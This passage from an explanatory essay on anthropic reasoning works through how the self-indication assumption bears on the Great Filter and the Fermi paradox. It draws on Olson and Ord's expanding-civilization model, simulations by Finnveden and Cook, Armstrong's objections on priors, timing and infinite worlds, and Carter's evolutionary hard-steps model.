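The calculations so far took the limit on e × q as given, either Xu's 10⁻¹⁰ or Hanson's 10⁻²². In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), the physicist S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord derive a limit from a model of civilizations that spread from galaxy to galaxy, and then apply SIA. With SIA added, they reach a gloomier conclusion than *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which Ord co-wrote. SIA divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and that of each expansion speed by the cube of the speed.

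### How much space is still empty

An expanding civilization in this model has spacecraft that can cross between galaxies, copy themselves from local materials and follow instructions. It has to supply the resources for only the first launch, and may gain thousands of superclusters of galaxies. The region it occupies grows as a sphere at a steady speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light. Crossing between galaxies takes far longer than anything the craft do on arrival, so the sphere grows about as fast as the craft fly. The sphere stops growing only where it meets another sphere, or when the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried the remaining galaxies out of reach. All expanding civilizations have the same v, the highest practical speed.

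Human-stage civilizations appear at random places. Their rate of appearance, γ, is the number that appear per cubic billion light-years per billion years in the most productive period of cosmic history. A fraction q of them expand, so expanding civilizations appear at the rate γ × q.

The model also needs a measure, s, of how much of the past could have affected us. To calculate s, the model adds up all the places and times from which light could have reached a given point by now, giving less weight to periods when fewer civilizations were appearing. Olson and Ord base those weights on the formation of Earth-like planets, with a lag of several billion years for evolution, and calculate that s is about 1,268 in the same units.

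At speed v, a civilization covers only v³ of the volume that light would cover in the same time. The expected number of expanding civilizations that could have reached a given point is therefore γ × q × v³ × s. They start independently of one another, so the chance that none has arrived is

share of space still empty = exp(−γ × q × v³ × s)

Suppose γ is 1, one civilization in a hundred expands, and v is half the speed of light. The expected number of arrivals at any point is then about 1.6, and about 20% of space is still empty. If only one civilization in a thousand expands, the expected number is 0.16 and 85% of space is still empty.

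### From the empty share to 1/q

SIA weights each world by the number of observers in our situation. Here that means members of human-stage civilizations that have appeared by themselves, at the present time, in a region nobody has occupied. Their number is proportional to γ multiplied by the empty share. Nobody has to guess how many people live in the huge civilizations of the distant future, because the total number of observers cancels, as it did in the general formula for SIA. With the priors included, the weight of a world is

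γ × exp(−γ × q × v³ × s) × P(γ) × P(q) × P(v)

Both factors in the first product depend on γ. A higher rate means more civilizations like ours, until expanding civilizations take up so much room that few others can appear.

Estimates of γ range over a hundred orders of magnitude or more, so Olson and Ord give it a log-uniform prior, with P(γ) proportional to 1/γ. The γ from SIA cancels the 1/γ from the prior and leaves only the exponential. Integrating that over all values of γ gives

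∫ exp(−γqv³s) dγ = [exp(−γ_min × qv³s) − exp(−γ_max × qv³s)] ÷ (qv³s)

If the range of γ is wide enough, the first exponential is close to 1 and the second is close to 0, so the bracket is close to 1. The constant s is the same in every world and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. What remains is

P(q) → P(q) ÷ q  P(v) → P(v) ÷ v³

To be wide enough, the range must have a lowest rate, γ_min, far below 1/s (about 0.001) and a highest rate, γ_max, far above 1 ÷ (q × v³ × s) for the smallest q and v under consideration. If the smallest q is 10⁻⁴ and the smallest v is 0.1, γ_max must be well above 10⁴. With a hundred billion galaxies in the observable universe, a rate of 10⁴ amounts to one new human-stage civilization per billion years for every two dozen galaxies, which is not unreasonably high.

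The last section reached the same factor of 1/q by assuming a sharp ceiling on e × q. Olson and Ord replace the ceiling with a gradual penalty. Because s drops out, their answer doesn't depend on the details of the cosmology or on when we appeared. They note that Grace had reached a similar conclusion from a different picture, in which the Milky Way is full of civilizations like ours.

As in the two-step model, nearly all the shift comes from SIA and hardly any from the emptiness of our region. Suppose γ could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and v is 0.5. Without the SIA factor of γ, finding our region unoccupied favours q = 0.001 over q = 0.5 by only about 1.03 to 1, but the ratio is 500 to 1 when that factor is included.

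The exact power of q depends on the log-uniform prior. If each factor of ten in γ were half as probable as the one below it, the cancellation would be incomplete and the 500 would fall to about 77.

The shift also vanishes in the limit where q × v³ is so small that both exponents are close to zero. The bracket is then approximately (γ_max − γ_min) × qv³s, which cancels the qv³s in the denominator and leaves a constant, so P(q) and P(v) don't change. Olson and Ord regard this as a consistency check. Someone who is certain from the start that civilizations practically never expand, or expand very slowly, already believes that there is room for as many human-stage civilizations as nature can produce, so making expansion even rarer would free no more space.

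For anyone less certain, the same limit caps the advantage of a small q. As q falls, the weight rises in proportion to 1/q until q reaches about 1 ÷ (γ_max × v³ × s), then levels off.

### How bad the news is

Olson and Ord illustrate the effect on speed with two lectures. One convincing expert explains why fast spaceflight faces insurmountable difficulties, and an equally convincing one describes what a mature technology could do. You leave thinking that the practical limit is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 of the speed of light. SIA then multiplies the odds by

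(0.9 ÷ 0.1)³ = 729

in favour of the slow world, which ends up with a probability of about 99.9%. At the lower speed, a given number of expanding civilizations would have taken 729 times less space, which leaves room for 729 times as many civilizations like ours.

This is a strong conclusion about engineering to draw from the fact that we exist. Olson and Ord accept that this makes their reasoning vulnerable, and they present the low speed as a prediction for testing SIA.

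The effect on q can be much gentler. Suppose that you consider every value between 0.01 and 1 equally likely, which makes your average estimate about 0.5. Dividing by q turns this uniform prior into a log-uniform one, and the new average is

0.99 ÷ ln 100 ≈ 0.21

So the chance falls from about one in two to about one in five, which is bad but far from certain doom. The probability that q is below 0.1 rises from 9% to 50%.

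Suppose instead that you give even odds to two possibilities: either half of all human-stage civilizations expand, or only one in a thousand does. SIA makes the second 500 times as likely as the first (0.5 ÷ 0.001), and your average estimate of q drops from 0.25 to 0.002. The first prior's average was only twice as high as this one's. The two priors differ mainly in how much probability they give to small values of q.

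| Prior on q | Average before SIA | Average after SIA |
|---|---|---|
| uniform from 0.01 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| uniform from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 50% on 0.5, 50% on 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 99% on 0.5, 1% on 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

A single formula produces the last column. The new average is the integral of q × P(q)/q, which is 1, divided by the integral of P(q)/q, so

average after SIA = 1 ÷ (prior average of 1/q)

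This is the harmonic mean of the prior, and small values dominate it. If you assign probability p to q being at most some small number ε, the new average can't exceed ε ÷ p, as long as ε is not so small that the weight has levelled off. In the bottom row, the limit is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.01, or 0.0001. Even if you were sure that every civilization expands in the other 99% of cases, the new average would still be 0.0001.

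So how pessimistic the conclusion is again depends on the lower tail of the prior. A uniform prior is less modest than it looks, because it gives a probability of only about 0.1% to q being below one in a thousand. That is a very confident assumption about a feat that requires surviving long enough, building machines nobody has yet built, and wanting to use them.

### A small chance in a universe that fills up

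The universe can still fill with expanding civilizations even if almost none get past the late filter, because SIA also raises the number that try. For any given q, the combined weight per factor of ten in γ peaks where γ = 1 ÷ (q × v³ × s). At that peak, the rate of expanding civilizations, γ × q, is 1 ÷ (v³ × s), which doesn't depend on q.

The table gives this peak rate for v = 0.5, as the number of civilizations appearing per billion years in a volume the size of today's observable universe.

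| q | Human-stage civilizations | Expanding civilizations | Space still empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,300 | 2,650 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 265,000 | 2,650 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 26.5 million | 2,650 | 37% |

In the bottom row, a civilization like ours has a one in ten thousand chance of expanding, yet the universe fills up as fast as in the top row. A late filter of this kind is very bad for each civilization that faces it, but it doesn't change how much of the universe ends up occupied.

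The peak is only the most favoured rate. Across all rates, the expected number of arrivals at a given point, x, has a probability density of e⁻ˣ after SIA. The share of the universe still empty is also e⁻ˣ, so every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Someone who accepts SIA and this model should therefore expect that, on average, expanding civilizations already hold about half of the universe.

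That is less absurd than it sounds, because a fast-expanding civilization is hard to see before it arrives. It is visible from a given point only if its light has arrived and its spacecraft have not, and at high speeds the craft follow closely behind the light. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, had already used SIA to ask whether we should expect to see one. In the model above, the probability that at least one is visible is 1 − v³, or 27% at nine tenths of the speed of light and 88% at half. A search that ruled out any visible civilizations would lower the average occupied share from 50% to 42% at the higher speed and 11% at the lower one. It would also remove the preference for slow speeds, but it would leave the estimate of q unchanged.

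Two of Olson's earlier papers support this picture without relying on SIA. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) found that life can fill the universe quickly even if expanding civilizations appear rarely, and that the nearest visible one would almost always be at a cosmological distance. *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) found that we might see no such civilizations beyond the Milky Way even if they already filled a substantial fraction of the universe.

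### Two simulations

Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* had reached a similar result in 2019 by counting planets. He combined estimates of planet formation with an average of 4.55 billion years for a civilization to develop, which is how long ours took, and assumed that spacecraft travel at 80% of the speed of light. The estimate that about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ planets could have sent someone here by now comes from this calculation.

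If N is that number and f is the chance that a given planet produces an intergalactic civilization, the probability that none of the N planets has done so is (1 − f)ᴺ, which is very nearly exp(−f × N). This practically rules out any f above 10⁻¹⁵. SIA then favours the highest remaining values, and Finnveden's median estimate for f is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. A hand calculation based on the reasoning behind Olson and Ord's integral gives almost the same number. If a log-uniform prior and the SIA weighting cancel, the density of f is proportional to exp(−f × N), and its median is ln 2 ÷ N ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

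The prior on the origin of life hardly affects the median for f. Finnveden took the bell curve from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* but centred it on one origin per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. Moving the centre back to one origin per planet changes the median only from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

He then simulated the spread of civilizations until about 60 billion years after the Big Bang. If spacecraft left Earth now, other civilizations would on average already hold 95% of the space the craft could ever reach by the time the craft arrived. If we stayed on Earth, other civilizations would eventually take about two thirds of the remaining 5%. The speed of travel doesn't affect these shares if the craft can keep regaining their initial speed. With faster travel, civilizations from more planets could have reached us, which lowers the estimate of f, but civilizations from more planets could also compete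 with us later, and the two effects cancel.

Tristan Cook's more complex simulation, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), varies eight quantities, including the number and difficulty of evolutionary steps, how long planets stay habitable, how early the universe became habitable, and the speed of expansion. It also reproduces Olson and Ord's division by q. Under SIA, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1% for each of three priors on how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. Cook concludes that someone who accepts SIA should be almost certain that many expanding civilizations will exist in our future light cone, the region that a signal leaving Earth now could ever reach. Other anthropic principles can give the opposite answer in the same simulation.

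In the world that best fits our observations, out of a million drawn at random, about 2.5% of human-stage civilizations expand, at 80% of the speed of light. Around 7,000 expanding civilizations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, which implies about 280,000 at the human stage. The expanding civilizations already occupy 22% of space, and their light has reached 35% of it. An observer on Earth would typically wait another 1.5 billion years to see one.

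In that world, 39 out of 40 civilizations like ours never spread. If ours did, it could expect to control about 0.1% of its future light cone. That would still almost certainly include the whole Laniakea Supercluster, which has at least 100,000 galaxies.

### The floor under q

The Center on Long-Term Risk model sets a minimum of 1% for q, so the figure of 2.5% is not an estimate of how small q could be. With that minimum, SIA can change the odds between any two values of q by at most a factor of 100, and the best-fitting world is near the bottom of the allowed range. Finnveden's minimum is 10⁻⁴, which allows a factor of up to 10,000.

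The exact position of the floor matters little for Finnveden's purpose. SIA and the Fermi observation together determine f, the product of e and q, so making q ten times smaller makes the estimate of e ten times larger, and the universe fills up just the same. This holds only until e reaches 1, its maximum. Once q is below about 1 ÷ N, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, even a civilization on every suitable planet would not be enough to fill the universe. Suitable planets everywhere would then have civilizations, but practically none of those civilizations would expand.

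SIA strongly favours this crowded but quiet universe if the prior allows it. Suppose you assign a 1% probability to intergalactic expansion being impossible, spread the other 99% log-uniformly over values of q from 10⁻⁴ to 1, and give e a log-uniform prior that extends up to 1. After SIA, the odds are more than a hundred billion to one that expansion is impossible. The near-certainty that others will fill the universe therefore depends on a prior that rules out this possibility.

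Finnveden gives a practical reason for excluding the possibility that expansion between galaxies is impossible or nearly so. If it is, we have almost no influence over whether the universe fills with life.

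## Objections from priors, timing and infinite worlds

Grace's diagram of three planets leaves out how large the universe is and when its civilizations appear. In his 2010 reply, *SIA won't doom you*, Stuart Armstrong argued that both omissions matter. He wrote that SIA can raise, lower or leave unchanged the probability of a late filter, depending on the prior. But he suspected that once someone had worked through the reasonable priors, SIA would "still slightly increase the chance of doom".

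### Four worlds and an urn

Armstrong considers four equally likely worlds, two with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many human-stage civilizations as the other. The planet numbers in the table follow Grace's reading of his example, in which an early filter stops half of all planets before they reach our stage and a late filter stops none before then.

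| World | Planets | Human-stage civilizations | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, early filter | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| large, early filter | 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| small, late filter | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| large, late filter | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

SIA doubles the weight of both large worlds, one with an early filter and one with a late filter, so the probability of a late filter stays at 1/2. Armstrong shows that SIA can even be reassuring. He assigns probabilities of 1/30 to the small early-filter world, 2/30 to the large early-filter world, 18/30 to the small late-filter world and 9/30 to the large late-filter world. SIA then raises the probability of an early filter from 10% to 5/41, or about 12%.

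Grace answered that he had paired large early-filter worlds with small late-filter ones. For any fixed number of planets, SIA still shifts probability towards a late filter. With two planets, one reaches our stage if the filter is early and both do if it is late, so SIA favours the late filter by two to one. She also suggested adding the two worlds his list leaves out, a one-planet world with an early filter and a four-planet world with a late one. The early-filter worlds then contain an expected 1/2, 1 and 2 human-stage civilizations, and the late-filter worlds contain 1, 2 and 4. If all six worlds are equally likely beforehand, SIA raises the probability of a late filter from 1/2 to 2/3.

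She compared his example to drawing balls from one of two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 100 and the other only the fifty odd-numbered ones. Someone picks an urn, draws an unknown number of balls, and tells you that number 17 came up. This should make you think the odd urn twice as likely as the mixed one, because each draw from it had twice the chance of producing number 17. But if you had considered only four possibilities, two or four balls from the mixed urn and one or two from the odd urn, the chances of seeing number 17 would be 2%, 4%, 2% and 4%, and you would learn nothing about which urn it was. Nobody would conclude from this that number 17 is no evidence about the urn.

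Armstrong replied that the comparison between early and late worlds was not the point, since the effect of SIA depends on how probable the large and small worlds are within each pair. He is right about the mathematics. SIA multiplies the odds of a late filter by

(average number of human-stage civilizations if the filter is late) ÷ (average number if it is early)

In his first example both averages are 1.5, so nothing changes. In the reassuring one they are 4/3 and 5/3.

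By the formula, if a late filter lets 10¹¹ times as many planets reach our stage, universes with early filters would have to contain 10¹¹ times as many planets on average to cancel the shift. The difficulty of chemistry or evolution gives us no reason to expect that. So Armstrong's four worlds don't refute the argument, but they expose an assumption in premise 5, that the size of the universe is independent of where the filter lies.

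A different kind of prior blocks the shift by treating planets as unrelated. It gives equal probability to every possible way of distributing life among, say, a thousand planets. When you learn that Earth has life, the chance for each other planet stays at 50%, and the expected number of inhabited planets rises only from 500 to 500.5. This prior amounts to near-certainty that life is easy, because it gives a probability of over 99% to the total being between 450 and 550. Someone that sure has nothing left to learn about the early filter, and so rejects premise 2. Our actual uncertainty is mostly about chemistry and biology that all the planets share.

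The shift can be large even if SIA hardly changes the number of civilizations we should expect. In Xu's two-step example, the average chance of a star producing a human-stage civilization rises less than twelvefold, from about 4% to 50%, while our average chance of expanding collapses. The expected number of civilizations was already high before applying SIA because it came almost entirely from the few scenarios in which they are common, and SIA makes those scenarios the likely ones.

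### Civilizations of our own age

Armstrong argued that how strongly an empty sky suggests a filter depends on when a civilization arises. A civilization that evolved by some fluke within two thousand years of its galaxy's formation would probably be the first, so an empty sky would give it no reason to suspect a filter. If it arose a trillion years into its galaxy's life, an empty sky would be overwhelming evidence that something had stopped its predecessors. We know roughly how old our galaxy is, so SIA should count only civilizations that reached our stage at about the same time as we did. Armstrong concluded that SIA therefore "cannot tell us anything about the future".

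Grace accepted the narrower count but not the conclusion. If late-filter worlds have three times as many human-stage civilizations as early-filter worlds at every date, they also have three times as many today. The argument needs SIA only for inferences about the present and the past. If civilizations like ours have long been common and none has expanded, something has been preventing expansion, and it would be odd if that had ended just as we arrived.

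Later models include dates explicitly. Olson and Ord derived their division by q from only those civilizations that appear at the present time, and the Center on Long-Term Risk model simulates when civilizations arrive. Knowing our date therefore makes premise 4 more precise but does not remove the shift.

But Armstrong also described a world that these models practically exclude. In it, life takes several billion years to start and then meets no filter, so the galaxy is now full of civilizations at about our level, none of which has had time to spread. Armstrong called this world very unlikely, but pointed out that SIA raises its probability. Like a world with a late filter, it contains many civilizations like ours, so SIA favours it over a world with an early filter.

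How large is that boost compared with a late filter's? Suppose that a late-filter galaxy produces N civilizations, spread evenly over five billion years, while a synchronized galaxy produces the same number within a single million years. If the burst happens at our own date, the synchronized galaxy has 5,000 times as many civilizations of our age. But a burst could have come in any of 5,000 such periods, and the chance that it comes in ours is 1 in 5,000. Write s for the prior probability of a synchronized galaxy without a filter, and l for that of a late filter. The odds after SIA are

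(s ÷ 5,000) × N : l × (N ÷ 5,000) = s : l

The boost from timing cancels exactly, and the comparison comes down to how plausible synchrony was in the first place.

Synchrony is not plausible at all if planets develop independently. If each civilization is equally likely to appear at any time within a billion years, the chance that nine others appear in the same million-year period as the first is 1 in 10²⁷, while SIA favours a world with ten civilizations over a world with one by only ten to one. With a hundred civilizations, SIA contributes a factor of 100 and the chance of synchrony is 1 in 10²⁹⁷. The chance of synchrony falls exponentially as the number of civilizations rises, while the boost from SIA grows only in proportion to that number.

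A common cause could make synchrony much more likely. Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, discusses one candidate, the spread of microbes between stars on comets or debris. If life starts once and then reaches billions of planets, the first civilizations should be about the same age. Turchin argues that SIA strongly favours such galaxies. With about 10 billion habitable planets, a galaxy seeded this way would have 10 billion times as many planets with life as one where life started once and never spread.

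This is still far from the synchrony Armstrong needs. In Turchin's illustration, a seeded galaxy that nobody colonized would produce a billion civilizations over a few billion years, or one every one to ten years. Colonizing the galaxy takes a few million years, so around a million civilizations appear between the time the first sets out and the time its colonists have spread everywhere. Any one of them is about a million times more likely to meet somebody else's colonists than to have launched the first. Each therefore has a very small chance of expanding, even if nothing goes wrong at home. Turchin concludes that either the filter is ahead of us or a wave of colonization could arrive soon.

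So synchronized worlds weaken the argument, but only as far as someone can defend a substantial value of s. That would require a mechanism that delayed civilizations throughout the galaxy and then let them emerge within the time it takes one of them to spread. On present knowledge, a late filter seems much more plausible.

### Infinitely many observers

The calculations so far involve a finite number of civilizations, but space may be infinite. SIA appears to imply that it is, without any astronomical evidence. Ćirković points out in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* that SIA makes a universe with infinitely many observers infinitely more likely than any finite one. This is one of his several reasons for rejecting SIA.

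SIA can fail to give usable probabilities even if every candidate universe is finite. Suppose that the prior probability of a universe with n copies of you is proportional to 1/n². This is a legitimate prior because the sum of 1/n² over all positive whole numbers is finite. SIA multiplies each prior probability by n, which makes the results proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n is infinite, so the results can't be rescaled into probabilities that add up to 1.

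Grace's argument faces a worse difficulty if the universe is infinite. If her three-planet pattern repeats forever through space, there are infinitely many human-stage civilizations wherever the filter lies, and the infinities are the same size. Turchin grants that SIA does not help to choose between two hypotheses if both imply infinitely many observers. Neal's Full Non-indexical Conditioning has a similar limit. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, notes that it works well in small finite cases but runs into problems in a sufficiently large multiverse. If somebody with your memories is certain to exist somewhere under every hypothesis, learning that such a person exists does not help you choose between the hypotheses.

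The usual fix is to replace the total number of observers with their density, the number per unit of volume. Ćirković already mentions this option. In the repeated version of Grace's example, one planet in three reaches the human stage under either kind of early filter, and every planet does under the late filter. The densities are therefore again in the ratio 1:1:3, and the probability of a late filter returns to 60%.

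Armstrong later defended this approach in *Anthropics in infinite universes* (2021) with an analogy to gravity. He rejects the argument that our existence is no evidence about how easily life arises because life must arise somewhere in an infinite universe, however improbable it is. By the same reasoning, our observations would be no evidence about gravity, because even if gravity didn't exist, it would seem to exist in some places by chance. Nobody accepts this argument about gravity, and Armstrong sees no reason to treat the one about life differently.

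He defines the probability of X given Y using a large sphere centred on some location. Among the observers inside who see Y, some fraction also see X. If that fraction approaches a limit as the radius grows without bound, and the limit doesn't depend on where the sphere is centred, then the limit is the probability. He concedes that other definitions are possible, and that "radius" has no clear meaning in the curved spacetime of relativity.

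Even ordinary reasoning needs some such rule. You are more likely to be a commoner's child than a king's, because there are many more commoners. But in an infinite universe, as Turchin observes, one could list people in the order king, commoner, king, commoner, and never run out of either, which makes the two groups look equally large. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* raises the same problem for the belief that you live on a planet rather than being a brain that formed by chance in nearly empty space, since an infinite universe could contain infinitely many observers of both kinds.

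The four-planet example in *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* gives a justification that doesn't depend on totals, because Earth's chance of having life under each kind of filter is the same whether the universe contains four planets or infinitely many groups of four.

Comparing densities between universes with different physical laws could be very hard, because they might not share any natural unit of volume. Grace's argument only requires comparing universes that can have the same stars and planets and differ only in how often life gets past each step, so "per planet" means the same thing in all of them. The density of human-stage civilizations is also limited, because at most every suitable planet can produce one. This limit prevents the sums from growing without bound, as they can with unlimited totals. It also weakens Ćirković's complaint that SIA favours absurd hypotheses,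 such as 10⁹⁹ observers in a typical planetary system.

Turchin warns against confusing density with number. Hong Kong is among the most crowded places on Earth, but most people live elsewhere. Similarly, if panspermia multiplied the number of civilizations in a universe by 10 billion but only one inhabited universe in a trillion allowed it, civilizations in universes without panspermia would still outnumber those in universes with it by a hundred to one. The warning applies if the different kinds of universe all exist together, because we then have to multiply the density of civilizations in each kind by the share of space it occupies. If they are rival hypotheses about a single universe, as in Grace's argument, we multiply by the prior probability of each hypothesis instead.

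If all three of Grace's patterns exist, in equal shares of one infinite space, SIA is no longer needed. Three fifths of all human-stage civilizations are in late-filter regions, so anyone who reasons as a random member of all human-stage civilizations gets a 60% probability of a late filter. A commenter on *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised a similar case based on eternal inflation, a theory on which new regions of the universe keep forming. That case would work only if the difficulty of the steps varied from region to region.

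### The return of the classic argument

Someone could accept the tie and refuse to compare densities between universes. SIA would then give no evidence about where the filter lies, but it could also no longer cancel the classic doomsday argument.

Suppose two infinite universes have equally many civilizations per unit of volume. Civilizations in one average 200 billion people over their whole history, while those in the other average a trillion times as many because many of them expand. If both universes simply count as infinite, your existence favours neither. But among everyone who ever lives, a birth rank of around 100 billion is a trillion times as common in the universe of short histories, so having that rank shifts the odds towards that universe by a trillion to one. Turchin likewise concludes that once every possible observer exists, SIA turns into SSA and the doomsday argument holds.

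The prediction is then even worse than in the original version, where a single civilization's early end could be local bad luck. For the average across infinitely many civilizations to stay near 200 billion people, practically all of them have to fail to expand. If an expanding civilization has a trillion times as many people as one that stays at home, the average would double even if only one in a trillion expanded.

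Weighting universes by their density of people restores the cancellation. The universe of long histories has a trillion times as many people per unit of volume, which offsets the trillion-to-one penalty from birth rank. The same rule brings back Grace's shift, because human-stage civilizations are denser where the filter is late. Rejecting this rule isn't entirely consistent, since the birth-rank step already relies on a fraction of an infinite population, which has to be defined as a limit over larger and larger regions. One can still insist that such limits make sense only within a universe and not between universes, but anyone who does must accept the classic doomsday argument.

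## Evolutionary hard steps as evidence for an early filter

The calculations so far have treated e, the chance that a star produces a human-stage civilization, as almost unknown, so SIA could favour large values. The history of life on Earth gives some independent evidence about e. Several of the transitions that led to us seem to have happened only once, and the whole process took most of the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter inferred from this that civilizations like ours are extremely rare. If he is right, much of the Great Filter lies behind us.

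### Carter's coincidence

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared the time evolution took to produce a scientific civilization, about 4 billion years, with the total time the Sun burns hydrogen steadily, about 10 billion years. The first depends on the complexity of living things and the second on the physics of stars, so there is no obvious reason for them to be so close.

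Carter considered three possibilities for how long evolution would typically take to produce observers on a planet that stayed habitable forever. If it takes much less time than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier. If it takes about the same time, the match is an unexplained coincidence. Carter chose the third possibility, that it takes much longer. Most planets then never produce observers, but the few that do must produce them before their star fails, and probably after much of the star's life has passed.

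He models this slowness as a series of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. In a later paper he compares a hard step to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard if there is time for only a dozen.

Suppose that n hard steps must happen in order within a habitable window of length T, and that step i happens at a constant rate λᵢ once the previous step is complete. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then very nearly

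P(done by t) = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ ÷ n!

With five steps, doubling the window makes success 32 times as likely. Now consider only the rare planets that finish in time. Dividing by the same expression with t = T removes all the rates:

P(done by t, given done by T) = (t ÷ T)ⁿ
density of the finishing time = n × tⁿ⁻¹ ÷ Tⁿ

On these planets, the times of the steps are distributed like n random points on a line of length T. The average gap between neighbouring steps and the average time left after the last step are both T ÷ (n + 1).

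The gaps don't depend on how hard the steps are. Take a window of 5.5 billion years and two steps with expected waits of 100 billion and 100 trillion years. On planets that complete both, each step takes about 1.8 billion years on average, although the second is a thousand times harder. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, remark that a filter made of such steps would simply be a lack of time, not a barrier that halts evolution.

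### Counting the steps

In 1983, Carter concluded that there had been only one or two hard steps, because the Sun seemed to have about half its useful life left. His candidates were the genetic code and the final development of the human brain. He also mentioned that Earth's climate might fail long before the Sun did.

Later climate models supported this. The Sun is slowly brightening, and Earth will probably become too hot for complex life in about a billion years. If the window is 5.5 billion years long and 1 billion remain, then 5.5 ÷ (n + 1) = 1, which gives n = 4.5, so four or five hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter revised his range to between four and eight steps. He preferred five, or six if life began on Mars.

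The fit is not very sharp. The table applies the density formula to a civilization that appears after 4.5 of the 5.5 billion years.

| Hard steps, n | Average time left, billion years | Probability of our date, relative to one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Five hard steps fit only about twice as well as one. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) add a second clue, the roughly 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and the first life. With a habitable window of 5.4 billion years, that gap suggests 12.5 steps, while the 1.1 billion years they allow for the rest of the window suggests 3.9. They use six as a middle estimate and consider three to twelve plausible.

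The same mathematics has worked well for cancer, as Hanson and his co-authors point out. A cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, each with an expected wait much longer than a human life. Any one cell is therefore extremely unlikely to complete the series, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, and some 40% of people develop cancer. The risk rises with age following a power law, as the model predicts.

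### Humanity's early arrival

The same power law makes it puzzling that we appeared so early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some of them by a factor of two thousand. If planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable, life there has far more time to complete the steps, and most civilizations should appear in the distant future.

Hanson and colleagues calculated how early we are, using estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last. With six hard steps, we would be among the earliest 11% of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we would be among the earliest 1%.

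Their explanation is that expanding civilizations impose a deadline. If these will soon fill the universe, a civilization must appear early to find itself under an empty sky. They estimate that expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. A simpler explanation is that planets around small stars are bad places for complex life. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, present this as a prediction of the hard-steps model and calculate that something must make such planets more than 10,000 times less habitable than Earth.

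Neither explanation depends on how improbable the steps are in total. Hanson and his co-authors take the number of steps from Earth's history, then use our arrival date to estimate how often expanding civilizations appear. The puzzle also arises only if you think of yourself as a random draw from the civilizations of all periods. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Hanson's model implicitly uses SSA. Under SIA, civilizations that appear around red dwarfs in a trillion years are not in our situation, so their number does not affect our estimate. Our early arrival therefore gives a follower of SIA no reason to move the filter into the past.

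### Very slow steps and moderately slow ones

Carter knew that his argument left the size of the filter open. Ten steps, each with an expected wait 100 times the Sun's lifetime, would give a chance of success below 10⁻²⁰. A single step with an expected wait ten billion times the Sun's lifetime could make us unique in the galaxy. Both were illustrations, and the timing of evolution on Earth does not favour either.

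Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tried to estimate the difficulty directly. They fixed the number of transitions and gave each one's expected waiting time a log-uniform prior, ranging from the doubling time of a fast-growing bacterium to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated on the dates of up to four transitions: the origin of life, the first eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. Because observers exist only where every transition succeeded, they divided the probability of the dates by the probability that all the transitions occur before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

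The table shows the probability assigned to three levels of success for an Earth-like planet, before and after the update. It uses their chronology, which places oceans at 4.2 billion years ago, life at 3.8, eukaryotes at 1.8, and sex at 1.2, with a total window of 5.2 billion years.

| Transitions | Chance of success above 1% | Above 10⁻¹² | Above 10⁻²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| life, intelligence | 42% → 2.6% | 66% → 25% | 94% → 68% |
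| the same, plus eukaryotes | 27% → 0.2% | 51% → 6% | 84% → 30% |
| the same, plus sex | 18% → 0.03% | 39% → 1.4% | 71% → 11% |

With four transitions, there is an 89% probability that the chance of success is below 10⁻²⁴. On that estimate, we are probably alone in the observable universe.

The evidence counts mainly against fast steps. Four steps with expected waits of 100 million years each would almost never have taken 4.2 billion years. But the dates give almost no information about how slow a slow step is, because their probability levels off at n! ÷ Tⁿ as the expected waits grow. For four steps and a window of 5.2 billion years, that limit is 0.033.

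A hypothesis built to fit the dates sets the four expected waits equal to those on Earth, which were 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 billion years. A planet like ours would then have about a 73% chance of finishing in time. After the same correction, the probability density of Earth's dates is 0.044. The fossil record therefore favours a world where most Earth-like planets succeed over one where success is practically impossible, but only by 1.3 to 1.

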